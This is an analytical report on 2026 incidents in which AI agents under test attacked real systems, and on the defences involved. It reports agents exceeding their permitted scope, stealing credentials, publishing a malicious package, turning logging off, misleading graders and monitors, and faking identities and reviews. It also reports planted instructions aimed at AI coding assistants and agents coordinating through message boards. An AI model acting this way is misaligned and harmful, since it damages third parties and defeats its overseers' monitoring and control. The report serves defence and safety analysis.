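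The agents gained full control inside a Modal customer's container, a sealed-off space for running one program, but Modal says that its platform and the isolation between customers remained intact. This is limited evidence that the isolation is strong. The agents wanted a machine with internet access and already had one, so they had little reason to try to break out.

### Narrow credentials and broad ones

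Permission checks produced the clearest refusals inside Hugging Face. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained temporary credentials belonging to a single worker's machine. It could look up that machine and the program running on it, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. These checks did not stop the intrusion. Agents running the research model used the same kind of access to request new credentials for other services, which they then used to gain full control of a machine.

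The agents then used a stolen credential with much broader access to get into several clusters at once. It belonged to a connector, a shared account that linked Hugging Face's clusters, and a setup error had placed that account in a group with unrestricted administrator rights. According to noze, this error helped the agents more at that point than all the zero-days they had used. That may be a little strong, since they needed the zero-days to get close enough to steal the credential, but without the error the credential would not have given them administrator rights on all those clusters.

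Hugging Face also kept many keys in one place. The secrets store that the agents read held 136 keys, according to Tailscale (2026), which supplies Hugging Face's private network. One was a reusable key for adding automated-testing machines to that network. The agents copied it to machines outside the company and, by Tailscale's account, enrolled 181 of those machines over several days, though noze describes the 181 as devices the agents could reach. Hugging Face had made its code repositories reachable only from inside the network, but the agents got past this protection by joining the network with a valid key.

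Tailscale found no vulnerability in its own software. It recommends replacing reusable keys with short-lived proofs of identity that a cloud provider issues to a running machine. An intruder can't usefully copy these elsewhere if the owner configures them carefully. Tailscale sells products that do this, so it has an interest in the conclusion, although it also criticizes itself for not making the safer option easier to find. Its argument is sound for the 181 machines, but it doesn't show that the agents would have been stopped without those machines, because they already held administrator credentials obtained by other means.

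Short-lived credentials don't keep out an intruder that can issue new ones, and the agents exploited this weakness at both companies. A system that issues temporary credentials signs them with a secret key so that other systems can check they are genuine. At Hugging Face, the agents found such a key and began producing valid credentials themselves. The owner has to replace the signing key to lock out an intruder that has it.

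At OpenAI, the agents stole the package service's signing key on July 13. Six days later, agents running a different research model came across the key material in the service's storage, along with code for using it, and made themselves administrators again. Sperisen and colleagues had inferred from a smaller case that an intruder's leftovers would give the next agent a head start, as happened here. Some service accounts had more permissions than they needed, which also contributed to the spread through OpenAI's own cluster, according to Willison's summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

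Code review may have protected Hugging Face's published software, but the evidence for this is weak. The agents could write to the company's code storage, and they changed a private repository and submitted a proposed change that set off an automated test. Nobody merged the proposed change into the main code, and Hugging Face later confirmed that its published packages were unaltered. But the submission seems to have been a probe of the testing system, and the agents may never have tried to get malicious code released.

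### Alerts and the decision to stop

OpenAI staff saw part of the agents' activity three times before the break-in at Hugging Face: in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. On June 27 the detection tool worked and the responders understood much of what they had found, but the run continued. Responders had identified the message board in June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July 5 response were unaware of its existence and significance.

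OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had tuned its monitoring for the investigation to recognize the behavior in this incident, so the estimate may overstate how well a monitor would detect such behavior the first time. The estimate also assumes that someone would have acted on the page, which did not happen in June.

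According to noze, several layers of Hugging Face's security software also produced warnings during the attack, but nobody had combined them or given them enough priority to show its full extent. Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI system for sorting security alerts eventually connected them. The company describes volume as the main change for defenders, because thousands of failed attempts hid the few that worked (extracts from its timeline, posted by skybrian as *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*).

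The agents also tried to reduce the evidence they left. They ran the private network's software with logging turned off. Tailscale notes that this hides only one end of a connection, since the machine at the other end can still record it if the owner has turned on that kind of logging and set up an alert for mismatches. The agents also encoded much of what they sent, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face later recovered by working out the encoding. A company that relied on the simple search during an incident wouldn't know to revoke the other stolen credentials.

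Decoding all this by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face tried using AI models. The first providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Running the model locally also keeps stolen credentials from being sent to an outside provider.

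### What the companies changed

Both companies replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the machines the agents had controlled. The table lists their other main changes. The news site Forkast reported the changes to Hugging Face's connector and machine credentials, and the companies reported the rest themselves.

| Area | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Routes in and out | Removed the package service from the affected research environment; barred high-risk workloads from direct or indirect internet access, except through a cached service for specific needs | Closed both flaws in dataset processing |
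| Isolation | Requires virtual-machine sandboxes for untrusted code, with separate network controls around the sandbox and the cluster | Stricter checks on what may run in a cluster |
| Credentials | Removed shared credentials from new workloads; locked down the research model's weights | Split the shared connector into one credential per cluster; stopped workloads from requesting their machine's cloud credentials |
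| Alerts | Monitors the reasoning of capable models in all training and testing that involves tools; is adding decoys that raise an alarm when touched | Pages a responder within minutes of a severe alert, on any day of the week |

OpenAI also now requires responders to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Doubt is therefore enough reason to stop a run, whereas on June 27 the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The rule might also have limited the damage on July 19, when a network monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 and the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. A pause within an hour of the alert would have come before the agents read the secrets, assuming the rule covers alerts from that tool as well as from the reasoning monitors.

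These changes delay training. In late August OpenAI said that it had paused part of the training of its newest models to secure its research systems, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Another company might be less willing to accept such delays if its own models had not just broken into someone else's network.

Restoring the usual safeguards may help with less effort. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software from its consumer products reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If that reduction applied evenly to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would remain. Seven agents would have fewer discoveries to share, but in the actual attack a single agent found the credentials that let the others in. Safeguards on the model reduce the number of attempts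 on a network, but the network still needs defenses against the rest.

### How far one case can be generalized

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" but has found no sign of a long-term aim behind them. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models went to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal." The accounts differ somewhat on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. Hugging Face believes they broke in to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood conclude that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept the answers as legitimately earned. OpenAI later also reported that most of the agents already had the right answer and feared it would not be enough. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had found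 the answer, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

A quieter agent with a hidden aim might go unnoticed for longer than these agents did, because they made little effort to hide from people. OpenAI found that they tried to deceive the automated grader, but it found little sign that they tried to mislead human reviewers. Their traffic was also heavy enough to crash a service they depended on. The findings about permissions apply more directly to such an agent, since an overly broad credential gives the same access to any intruder who holds it.

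Some agents read the message board, concluded that the activity was unethical and declined to join. Another hesitated over whether an attack on Hugging Face was authorized, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO." A group of agents with a shared aim might not lose any members to such doubts.

Fixing a single error, such as the connector's administrator rights, might have ended the intrusion. But nobody has run the same agents against a copy of Hugging Face with one credential per cluster, or against a copy of OpenAI's network without the package service. The agents might have worked around a single fix, since they found a new way out of OpenAI about a day after testing resumed and switched channels when Hugging Face blocked them. The failed attempts could help show which controls were hardest to get around. OpenAI's report mentions a variety of other unsuccessful attacks but explains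 what blocked the agents in only a few cases, so most of the controls that worked remain unidentified.

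## Passwords, account checks and human review in two further incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in six runs. It explained in a September follow-up that this first search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Those runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, bringing the total to four incidents in seven runs. The company then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

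All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag challenges that Irregular built. The prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and they did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

### Weaknesses the models used

Opus 4.7 was looking for a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against that target without success, then found a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded user records from that company's live application and deleted an account.

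An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It then scanned roughly 9,000 other machines and got into one company's application by reading credentials from an exposed debug page and using SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a database to treat typed input as a command.

An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It then got onto another organization's machine and found a file with a password that gave it administrator access. In the other incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and a security company's automatic scanner leaked its credentials while installing the package.

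Well-known measures would have closed each of these routes. The measures in the table come from standard practice, not from a list by Anthropic. Anthropic says that weak passwords and missing logins were exploited in the July incidents, but not at which companies.

| Weakness | Routine measure |
|---|---|
| Weak passwords | Long random passwords, plus a second proof of identity at login |
| Services that answered requests without a login | Check identity and permission on every request |
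| Debug page that displayed credentials | Turn off debugging on public systems |
| SQL injection | Send user input to the database separately from the commands |
| Password in a readable file | Keep passwords in a protected store |
| Scanner with working credentials | Run unknown code on an isolated machine that holds no credentials |

Several of these measures remain nearly as effective against an attacker that never tires. An agent that could make 1,000 guesses a second at a login page would get through a list of 10,000 common passwords in ten seconds. At the same rate, it would need about 50 billion years on average to guess a random password of twelve letters and digits, which has 62^12 possibilities, or about 3 × 10^21. But an agent that finds the password written in a file doesn't have to guess it, so the second proof of identity is still worth having.

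The research model needed only one weak system among roughly 9,000. An organization that fixes the weaknesses in the table can expect an agent like this one to move on, but the agent could still find another organization with an exposed debug page. An agent with a reason to prefer one target may persist longer, as Opus 4.7's 1,800 actions suggest.

Anthropic had reached two of the organizations by July 30, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Inside the real company's system, Opus 4.7 found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. If nobody is monitoring a system, basic measures have to keep the agent out on their own.

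### Notices that forbid access

Many organizations display a notice on their systems saying that unauthorized access is forbidden. This may deter some agents, though it is unlikely to deter a criminal. Anthropic replayed part of the Opus 4.7 run many times, both unchanged and with small changes. The model acted against the real company's system in about 69% of the unchanged replays. When the researchers added a notice to the system's output saying that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions only read information. A more forceful prohibition in the operator's instructions reduced the rate to zero.

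Evidence that the company was real had almost no effect, because Opus 4.7 had already identified it as real and assumed the company had agreed to take part in the exercise.

Mythos 5 was harder to deter. At one decision point, adding signs of a real network raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. A flat statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading its package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder.

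A notice takes almost no effort to add and can turn away an agent that has misjudged its permissions. It should appear wherever an agent is about to act, because a warning on the front page may no longer influence the agent a few steps later. An agent that knows it has no permission and doesn't care would presumably ignore the notice.

### The phone number and the package registry

A document in the exercise contained instructions for a fictional company's employees to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for most Python software. By action 69 of 1,881, Mythos 5 had decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it.

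The model needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried many email providers, then searched for a free phone number. When it found none, it tried to get money to buy one, including by using credentials for payment processors and looking for cryptocurrency, but failed. It then found a free, disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked, and published the package at around action 1,400.

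Mythos 5 took about 1,300 actions, or 70% of the run, between the decision and publication. Anthropic says the runs in the four incidents each took 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the model's actions took roughly equal time, the delay was at least seven hours. A human attacker might have tried something else after hours of failed registrations, but Mythos 5 continued.

The model never satisfied the phone-number requirement. It avoided it by using an email provider that didn't ask for a number and whose addresses PyPI accepted. A registry that relies on email providers to check identity is only as well protected as the most lenient provider it accepts, and a list of blocked providers works only if it is complete. PyPI could have asked for a phone number directly, but that would also have burdened honest developers and excluded some of them.

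Charging money or requiring a paid service may stop an agent that has no funds. But companies are starting to give agents payment methods, and Mythos 5 has shown some willingness to misuse them. During training, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card after reasoning that this was acceptable in a sandbox. It was in a sandbox that time, but it later drew the same conclusion about the live internet.

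A sign-up check also mainly slows an agent's first attempt. Once Mythos 5 had an account, it published three versions of the package, and it was preparing a second package when the session timed out. If one agent shares its account with others, they skip the check entirely. A platform that finds a malicious package therefore needs to close the account that published it, and any related accounts, so that the next attempt requires a new registration.

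PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package in under an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic now believes all of them belonged to security vendors that install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. It reports leaked credentials from only one, so the isolation apparently worked in most cases. The model used the leaked credentials to enter that vendor's live database. Removing the package could not undo this, because the credentials still worked.

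The hours of delay before publication didn't help the defenders either, because Anthropic was not monitoring the run as it happened and PyPI had no package to inspect until the model uploaded one. A registry could treat a long series of failed sign-ups as a warning, or hold packages from new accounts until it has scanned them.

### The attempt on an open-source project

The incident that led AISI to pause its riskiest cyber tests took place in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, both in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17.

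Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the Mythos 5 share at nine of 43 runs, about one in five. That is far above the one in 23,500 that Anthropic first found in its own tests. All of AISI's agents had an open connection, and the task was hard. An error in some prompts also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. In other runs, the agent had the instructions it needed but still overstepped.

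In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a site where developers share and discuss code, and mistook a public project for part of the exercise. It proposed a change that it described as a fix for a crash but that contained malicious code. According to a summary from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent then emailed both project maintainers under invented identities and hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report. It also left a fake automated message saying that the change had been approved.

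A GitHub user who was not involved in the test became suspicious, ran the code in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it was malware. The agent denied this, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. It waited a few minutes between the two posts so that they would not look coordinated. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent replaced the malicious code with a new variant while claiming to have corrected an honest mistake.

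The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had learned of the activity only when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. As with the message board at OpenAI, the agents did not need a private channel to share what they had gained.

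### How much a reviewer can stop

On GitHub, anyone with an account can propose a change to a public project, but only people with the right permissions can accept it. The agent did not get around that rule. Its only way to get the change accepted was through a maintainer, so it focused on persuading one to approve it. AISI concludes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier."

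An agent with an account can also submit proposals with little effort beyond generating the text and code, while a volunteer has to spend time reviewing each one. If each reviewer catches 99 of every 100 malicious changes, an agent that submits one to each of 100 projects has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. If every project requires two reviewers who judge independently, the chance falls to about 1%.

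The agent tried to supply its own second opinion by faking an endorsement. A project can defend against this by counting only approvals from people it already trusts, and GitHub can enforce that rule automatically. An agent can still deceive two real reviewers with the same story, so their errors will not be fully independent.

Reviewers also miss things when warnings are frequent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks faster than people could deal with them, and that some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A volunteer maintainer who faces a persistent agent is in a worse position than these reviewers, who were employees checking their own company's systems with nobody trying to deceive them.

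An AI reviewer would save time, but a persuasive explanation can mislead it too. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning had misled it into treating everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% once that reasoning was removed. Human and AI code reviewers should likewise examine what the code does before reading the author's account. AI reviewers also have to treat text in the project as untrusted, since the agent had planted instructions there for AI assistants to follow.

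The user who tested the code ran it in an isolated environment, which was safer than judging it by eye. The agent briefly gained access to that environment, but isolation limits the damage even when the reviewer guesses wrong, so it depends less on the reviewer's vigilance than approval does. Someone must still decide that the code is worth testing, and malicious code may appear harmless during a short test.

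Maintainers may have to deal with more of these attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the newer OpenAI model tried supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI simulated the whole scenario, again with the filters against hacking turned off.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

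In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company thought the models' mistaking real systems for simulated ones was arguably reasonable, given their prompts. On that view, the main remedy was to configure the tests properly.

Anthropic revised this judgment in September, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the PyPI run one at a time, without the earlier context, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

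The follow-up also weakens the most reassuring part of the July report, in which the research model recognized a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the original stop may have been luck.

AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the incident on GitHub in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, after recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5. METR has also been given access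 to Anthropic's records and staff for an independent investigation of the four incidents in Anthropic's own tests.

The operational explanation is still partly right. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended, and it acknowledges that it relied largely on that one defense. It now asks outside testers to cut off internet access by default, confirm that each challenge has a solution, and monitor runs live. Prompts must also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," because a prompt that says there is no internet access may be wrong.

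The organizations that the agents attacked had no control over any of this. Better-trained models would reduce the number of attacks but not end them. In Anthropic's simulated version of the challenges, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The automated tester was trying to provoke misbehavior, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary test.

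## Memory safety and proofs of correctness

Passwords, permission checks and code review depend on software behaving as written. A memory error can undermine them by letting someone change what a program does while it runs. Developers can write the program in a language that rules these errors out, run it with protections that make the errors harder to exploit, or prove mathematically that the errors cannot occur.

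### A small memory error

A teacher's program written in C might reserve four places in memory for test scores and keep the number of pupils in the next place.

| Place in memory | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (number of pupils) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 71 | 64 | 88 | 59 | 4 |
| After someone enters a fifth score, 90 | 71 | 64 | 88 | 59 | 90 |

C does not check whether the list has a fifth place before writing there. If the programmer also forgot to check, the new score overwrites the number of pupils, and the program then reports a class of 90. Reading past the end of the list is also a memory error, as is using memory after the program has released it and another part of the program has stored something else there.

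The damage in this example is a wrong number, but in other programs the neighboring memory holds a password or the address of the code to run next. An intruder who can overwrite that address may be able to make the program run code they choose.

### Languages that prevent memory errors

Rust, Go and Java are memory-safe languages. If a Rust program has room for four scores and tries to write a fifth, it stops before changing any other memory. Rust's compiler also rejects programs that might use memory after giving it back. A memory-safe language is a barrier to exploiting these flaws, although an agent may still be able to crash the program.

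Rust's memory safety has gaps. Programmers can mark blocks of code as "unsafe", for example to control hardware directly, and take responsibility there for some checks the compiler would otherwise make. Many Rust programs call older libraries written in C. The protection also depends on the compiler translating the code correctly and the processor running it correctly.

Memory-safe languages also don't fully protect programs that generate other programs. V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, turns a web page's code into machine instructions while the page is open. If V8 wrongly treats a check as unnecessary and omits it, those instructions can contain a memory error even if V8 itself is written in a safe language.

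Google has the best-known field data. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reported that memory errors had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, a rate of 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. It fixed the vulnerability before release.

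A rate based on one flaw is imprecise, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The 95% confidence interval extends to about 1.1 flaws per million lines, which is still about 900 times lower than the rate in the older code. A bigger uncertainty is that researchers have had much longer to search the older code. AI agents may find more flaws in both the older and newer code.

Most organizations can't replace all their C and C++ soon, and even code that has been tested for a long time can still contain memory errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a test on about 830 entry points into open-source software covered by Google's automated testing service. The model received fully patched versions and no hints about where to look. It caused at least a memory-error crash in 80% of the targets, but took control of which instructions the program ran in only 13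 targets.

### Protections that make errors harder to exploit

Operating systems and processors have protections for programs that still contain memory errors. Address randomization hides where code and data sit in memory. A stack canary is a secret value placed next to important data, and the program stops if an overflow changes the value. Both protections depend on a secret, so they only slow an intruder who can read memory or guess part of what is hidden.

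Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, introduced with the iPhone 17, adds a check in the processor. Each piece of memory carries a small tag, and a program can use the memory only through a pointer (a stored address) with the same tag. Neighboring pieces have different tags, so this reliably stops an overflow from one piece into the next. It would protect the teacher's program only if the scores and the number of pupils were in separately tagged pieces.

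An intruder who can aim at other memory might hit a matching tag by luck. Four-bit tags have 16 possible values, so a random guess succeeds about one time in 16, and the chance that at least one of 20 independent guesses succeeds is about 72%. But a wrong guess ends the program and can leave a crash report. Tagging therefore makes each attempt less likely to succeed and, if someone acts on crash reports, more likely to get the intruder expelled.

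Apple (2025) wrote in *Memory Integrity Enforcement* that its own researchers could not rebuild several earlier real-world attacks to get past the new protection. This is encouraging, but Apple tested it against human experts before the strongest hacking models existed.

A sandbox instead limits what an intruder can reach after exploiting the error. V8's heap sandbox, for example, confines a corrupted JavaScript object to one region of memory. This protection works only if the sandbox has no flaws of its own.

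### What happens when researchers switch the protections on

ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were attempting in July, compares results with defenses turned on and off, which most offensive-security evaluations don't do. It has 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, most of which involve memory errors (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). There are 520 tasks in ordinary programs such as video and encryption software, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel.

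The agent receives the source code, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It has two hours to turn these into a working exploit. To succeed, it must run code with privileges it should not have and retrieve a secret string. An AI judge then checks that the agent used the intended vulnerability.

The researchers first ran every task with the main protections off. They then reran the tasks each model had solved, with protections such as address randomization and the V8 sandbox turned on. The table shows the number of successes with the protections off and on.

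| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

The protections eliminated every success by the four weakest models, but Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes. Defenders testing only the weaker models could have wrongly concluded that the protections would also stop stronger ones. The stronger models got around address randomization partly by guessing only the few bits they needed, and escaped the V8 sandbox using techniques that were already public.

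The drop probably overstates the effect of the protections, because the researchers reran only tasks that the agent had already solved. If the agent had a 70% chance of solving each of those 157 tasks with the protections still off, it would solve only about 110 on a rerun. Rerunning the same tasks without protections would show how much of the drop was due to luck.

The time limit may also have made a delay look like a complete block. In a separate experiment without the protections, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours, and its progress had not clearly leveled off by the six-hour mark. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about half an hour. More time with the protections on might therefore have helped Mythos Preview but made little difference to Opus 4.6.

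The protections can also work together. GPT-5.4 built a full exploit from a V8 flaw that at first appeared to cause only a harmless error in the released software. When Wang and colleagues restored the protections, address randomization kept the model from reliably working out the addresses it needed, and the sandboxes blocked later steps.

Agents often succeeded through a different vulnerability from the one they had been given. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret string in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it did not use the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 retrieved the string in 210 tasks and did not use the intended flaw in 90. Fixing one memory error may therefore do little to stop an agent if a similar one is nearby, whereas a memory-safe language removes the whole class of errors.

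### The tasks no model has solved

By OpenAI's count, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, which leaves 700 that at least one model had solved. In the May study, the models together had solved 239, including the six-hour runs. The counts are not directly comparable, because most of the May results came from a single attempt at each task, while OpenAI's models had made many.

Defenses should not get credit for all 198, because Wang and colleagues did not have a known working exploit for every task and acknowledge that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Redwood Research found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat in July had usually been given an impossible task by mistake.

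A later version of the benchmark has 869 tasks and keeps agents offline. GPT-6 Astra solved 42.4% of the benchmark, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. This score isn't comparable with those in the table either, because OpenAI limited tokens instead of time.

### Firefox without its outer defenses

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a standard test that the company based on its earlier experiment in which Opus 4.6 tried to exploit flaws in Firefox. The model being tested receives crashes from 50 categories of flaw in Firefox 147 and has to develop one into an exploit that reads and copies a secret file. It makes five attempts for each category, 250 in all.

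The target is Firefox's JavaScript engine running on its own, without the sandbox that normally separates it from the rest of the computer or several other defenses. Exploiting the engine is therefore one part of an attack on a Firefox user. Firefox 148 had already fixed the flaws.

| Model | Attempts that produced a full exploit |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70.8% |
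| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.4% |

Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely finished the exploit. The tedious work between a crash and a working exploit seems to have held back this weaker model but not the two stronger ones, which fits Carlini and colleagues' warning about friction. The test can't show whether Firefox's sandbox would have stopped the stronger models.

Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, even when an attempt started from a different category, so the 70.8% doesn't measure the chance of exploiting a typical Firefox flaw. When Anthropic removed those two, the model still succeeded using two others, so it needed only four usable flaws among everything it received.

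### Newer models against stronger protections

ExploitBench tests models on 41 past flaws in V8, with address randomization, stack canaries and the V8 sandbox switched on. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview ran its own code in V8 for 21 of the flaws. No other model managed this on the benchmark's standard software.

The reliability of exploits matters as well as their number. For one flaw, publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. An unreliable exploit can crash the target and alert its owner, so a more reliable one gives the defender less warning.

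By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI warns that the model's knowledge of old vulnerabilities may have inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 V8 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. OpenAI reports that on this test Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days, so memorization can't explain all of its success.

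Neither benchmark uses a complete browser, but OpenAI also tested Astra on one in a laboratory. Experts supervised the work for safety without contributing ideas, and the model could use up to 64 sub-agents. After 29 hours it had an exploit that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some protections in the official release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official version.

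In this one case, adding the missing protections delayed Astra by about half a day. Astra already had most of a working attack by then, so the delay might have been longer if it had faced the protections from the beginning. In a separate test, Astra took 12 hours to find and exploit a new flaw in a hardened operating-system kernel, starting with an ordinary user's access.

Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target. In April, outside testers had found that Mythos Preview could not produce a new exploit against a properly configured sandbox with current patches. These results justify continued investment in layered protection, but they apply to particular models with limited budgets. In an internal OpenAI test of 22 components like those used to contain or filter untrusted code and data, GPT-5.6 Sol broke one and Astra broke ten. OpenAI puts further layers around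 such components because it expects some to fail.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Testing shows how a program behaves on the inputs someone tried, while a proof can cover every input within its stated limits. The developer first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. A person or an AI model then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step.

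The specification for the teacher's program might require that no list of scores ever causes a write outside the four places. A valid proof would make that requirement a barrier, but it wouldn't show that the program calculates the average correctly or prevents a pupil from logging in as the teacher.

Such proofs are rare because they take so much labor. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and about three person-years for CompCert, a C compiler. One assumption behind memory-safe languages is that the compiler translates source code into machine instructions correctly, and a verified compiler's proof covers that translation.

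AI models are reducing the work these proofs require. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* describes how Claude fixed bugs in some libraries before it could complete the proofs.

The guarantees are narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. For example, one proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for the RISC-V family of processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover applications that call the library differently, run several threads at once or accept larger inputs.

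An agent trying to break in has good reason to try an input just over the size limit. The developer can close that gap by making the application reject larger inputs, provided the check is correct. Closing the other gaps requires either a broader proof or an application that uses the library only as the test programs do.

Proof checking also makes it safer to accept code from an AI model that might be misaligned. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a model's made-up proofs do no harm, because the checker will reject any that are invalid. The hard part is then choosing the right property to prove. A model that writes both the specification and the code could leave out the property that matters, so people still need to review the specification.

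### Which steps of the 2026 incidents would have failed

ExploitGym mostly tests the ability to exploit memory errors, but the agents attempting it in July got into Hugging Face largely by other means. The table covers the main steps at both companies, based on OpenAI's technical report. The last column is an estimate of what would have happened if none of the software involved had memory errors.

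| Step | Weakness | Blocked by memory safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Become administrator of OpenAI's package service in June | The service accepted a forged credential | No |
| Reach the internet through the package service in July | The service fetched outside addresses for the agents | No |
| Take over the virtual machine around the sandbox | Unclear | Possibly |
| Use other people's Hugging Face accounts | Exposed credentials | No |
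| Read files from a Hugging Face worker | The data loader opened local files on request | No |
| Read part of a worker's memory | The program read past the end of a memory area | Yes |
| Run commands on a worker | The program treated text in a dataset as an instruction | No |
| Become administrator of several clusters | A shared account had excessive rights | No |
| Join Hugging Face's private network | A stolen key was reusable | No |
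| Steal the package service's signing key | The service ran code hidden in a software package | No |
| Take over a machine at OpenAI on July 19 | A known flaw in the Linux kernel | Possibly |

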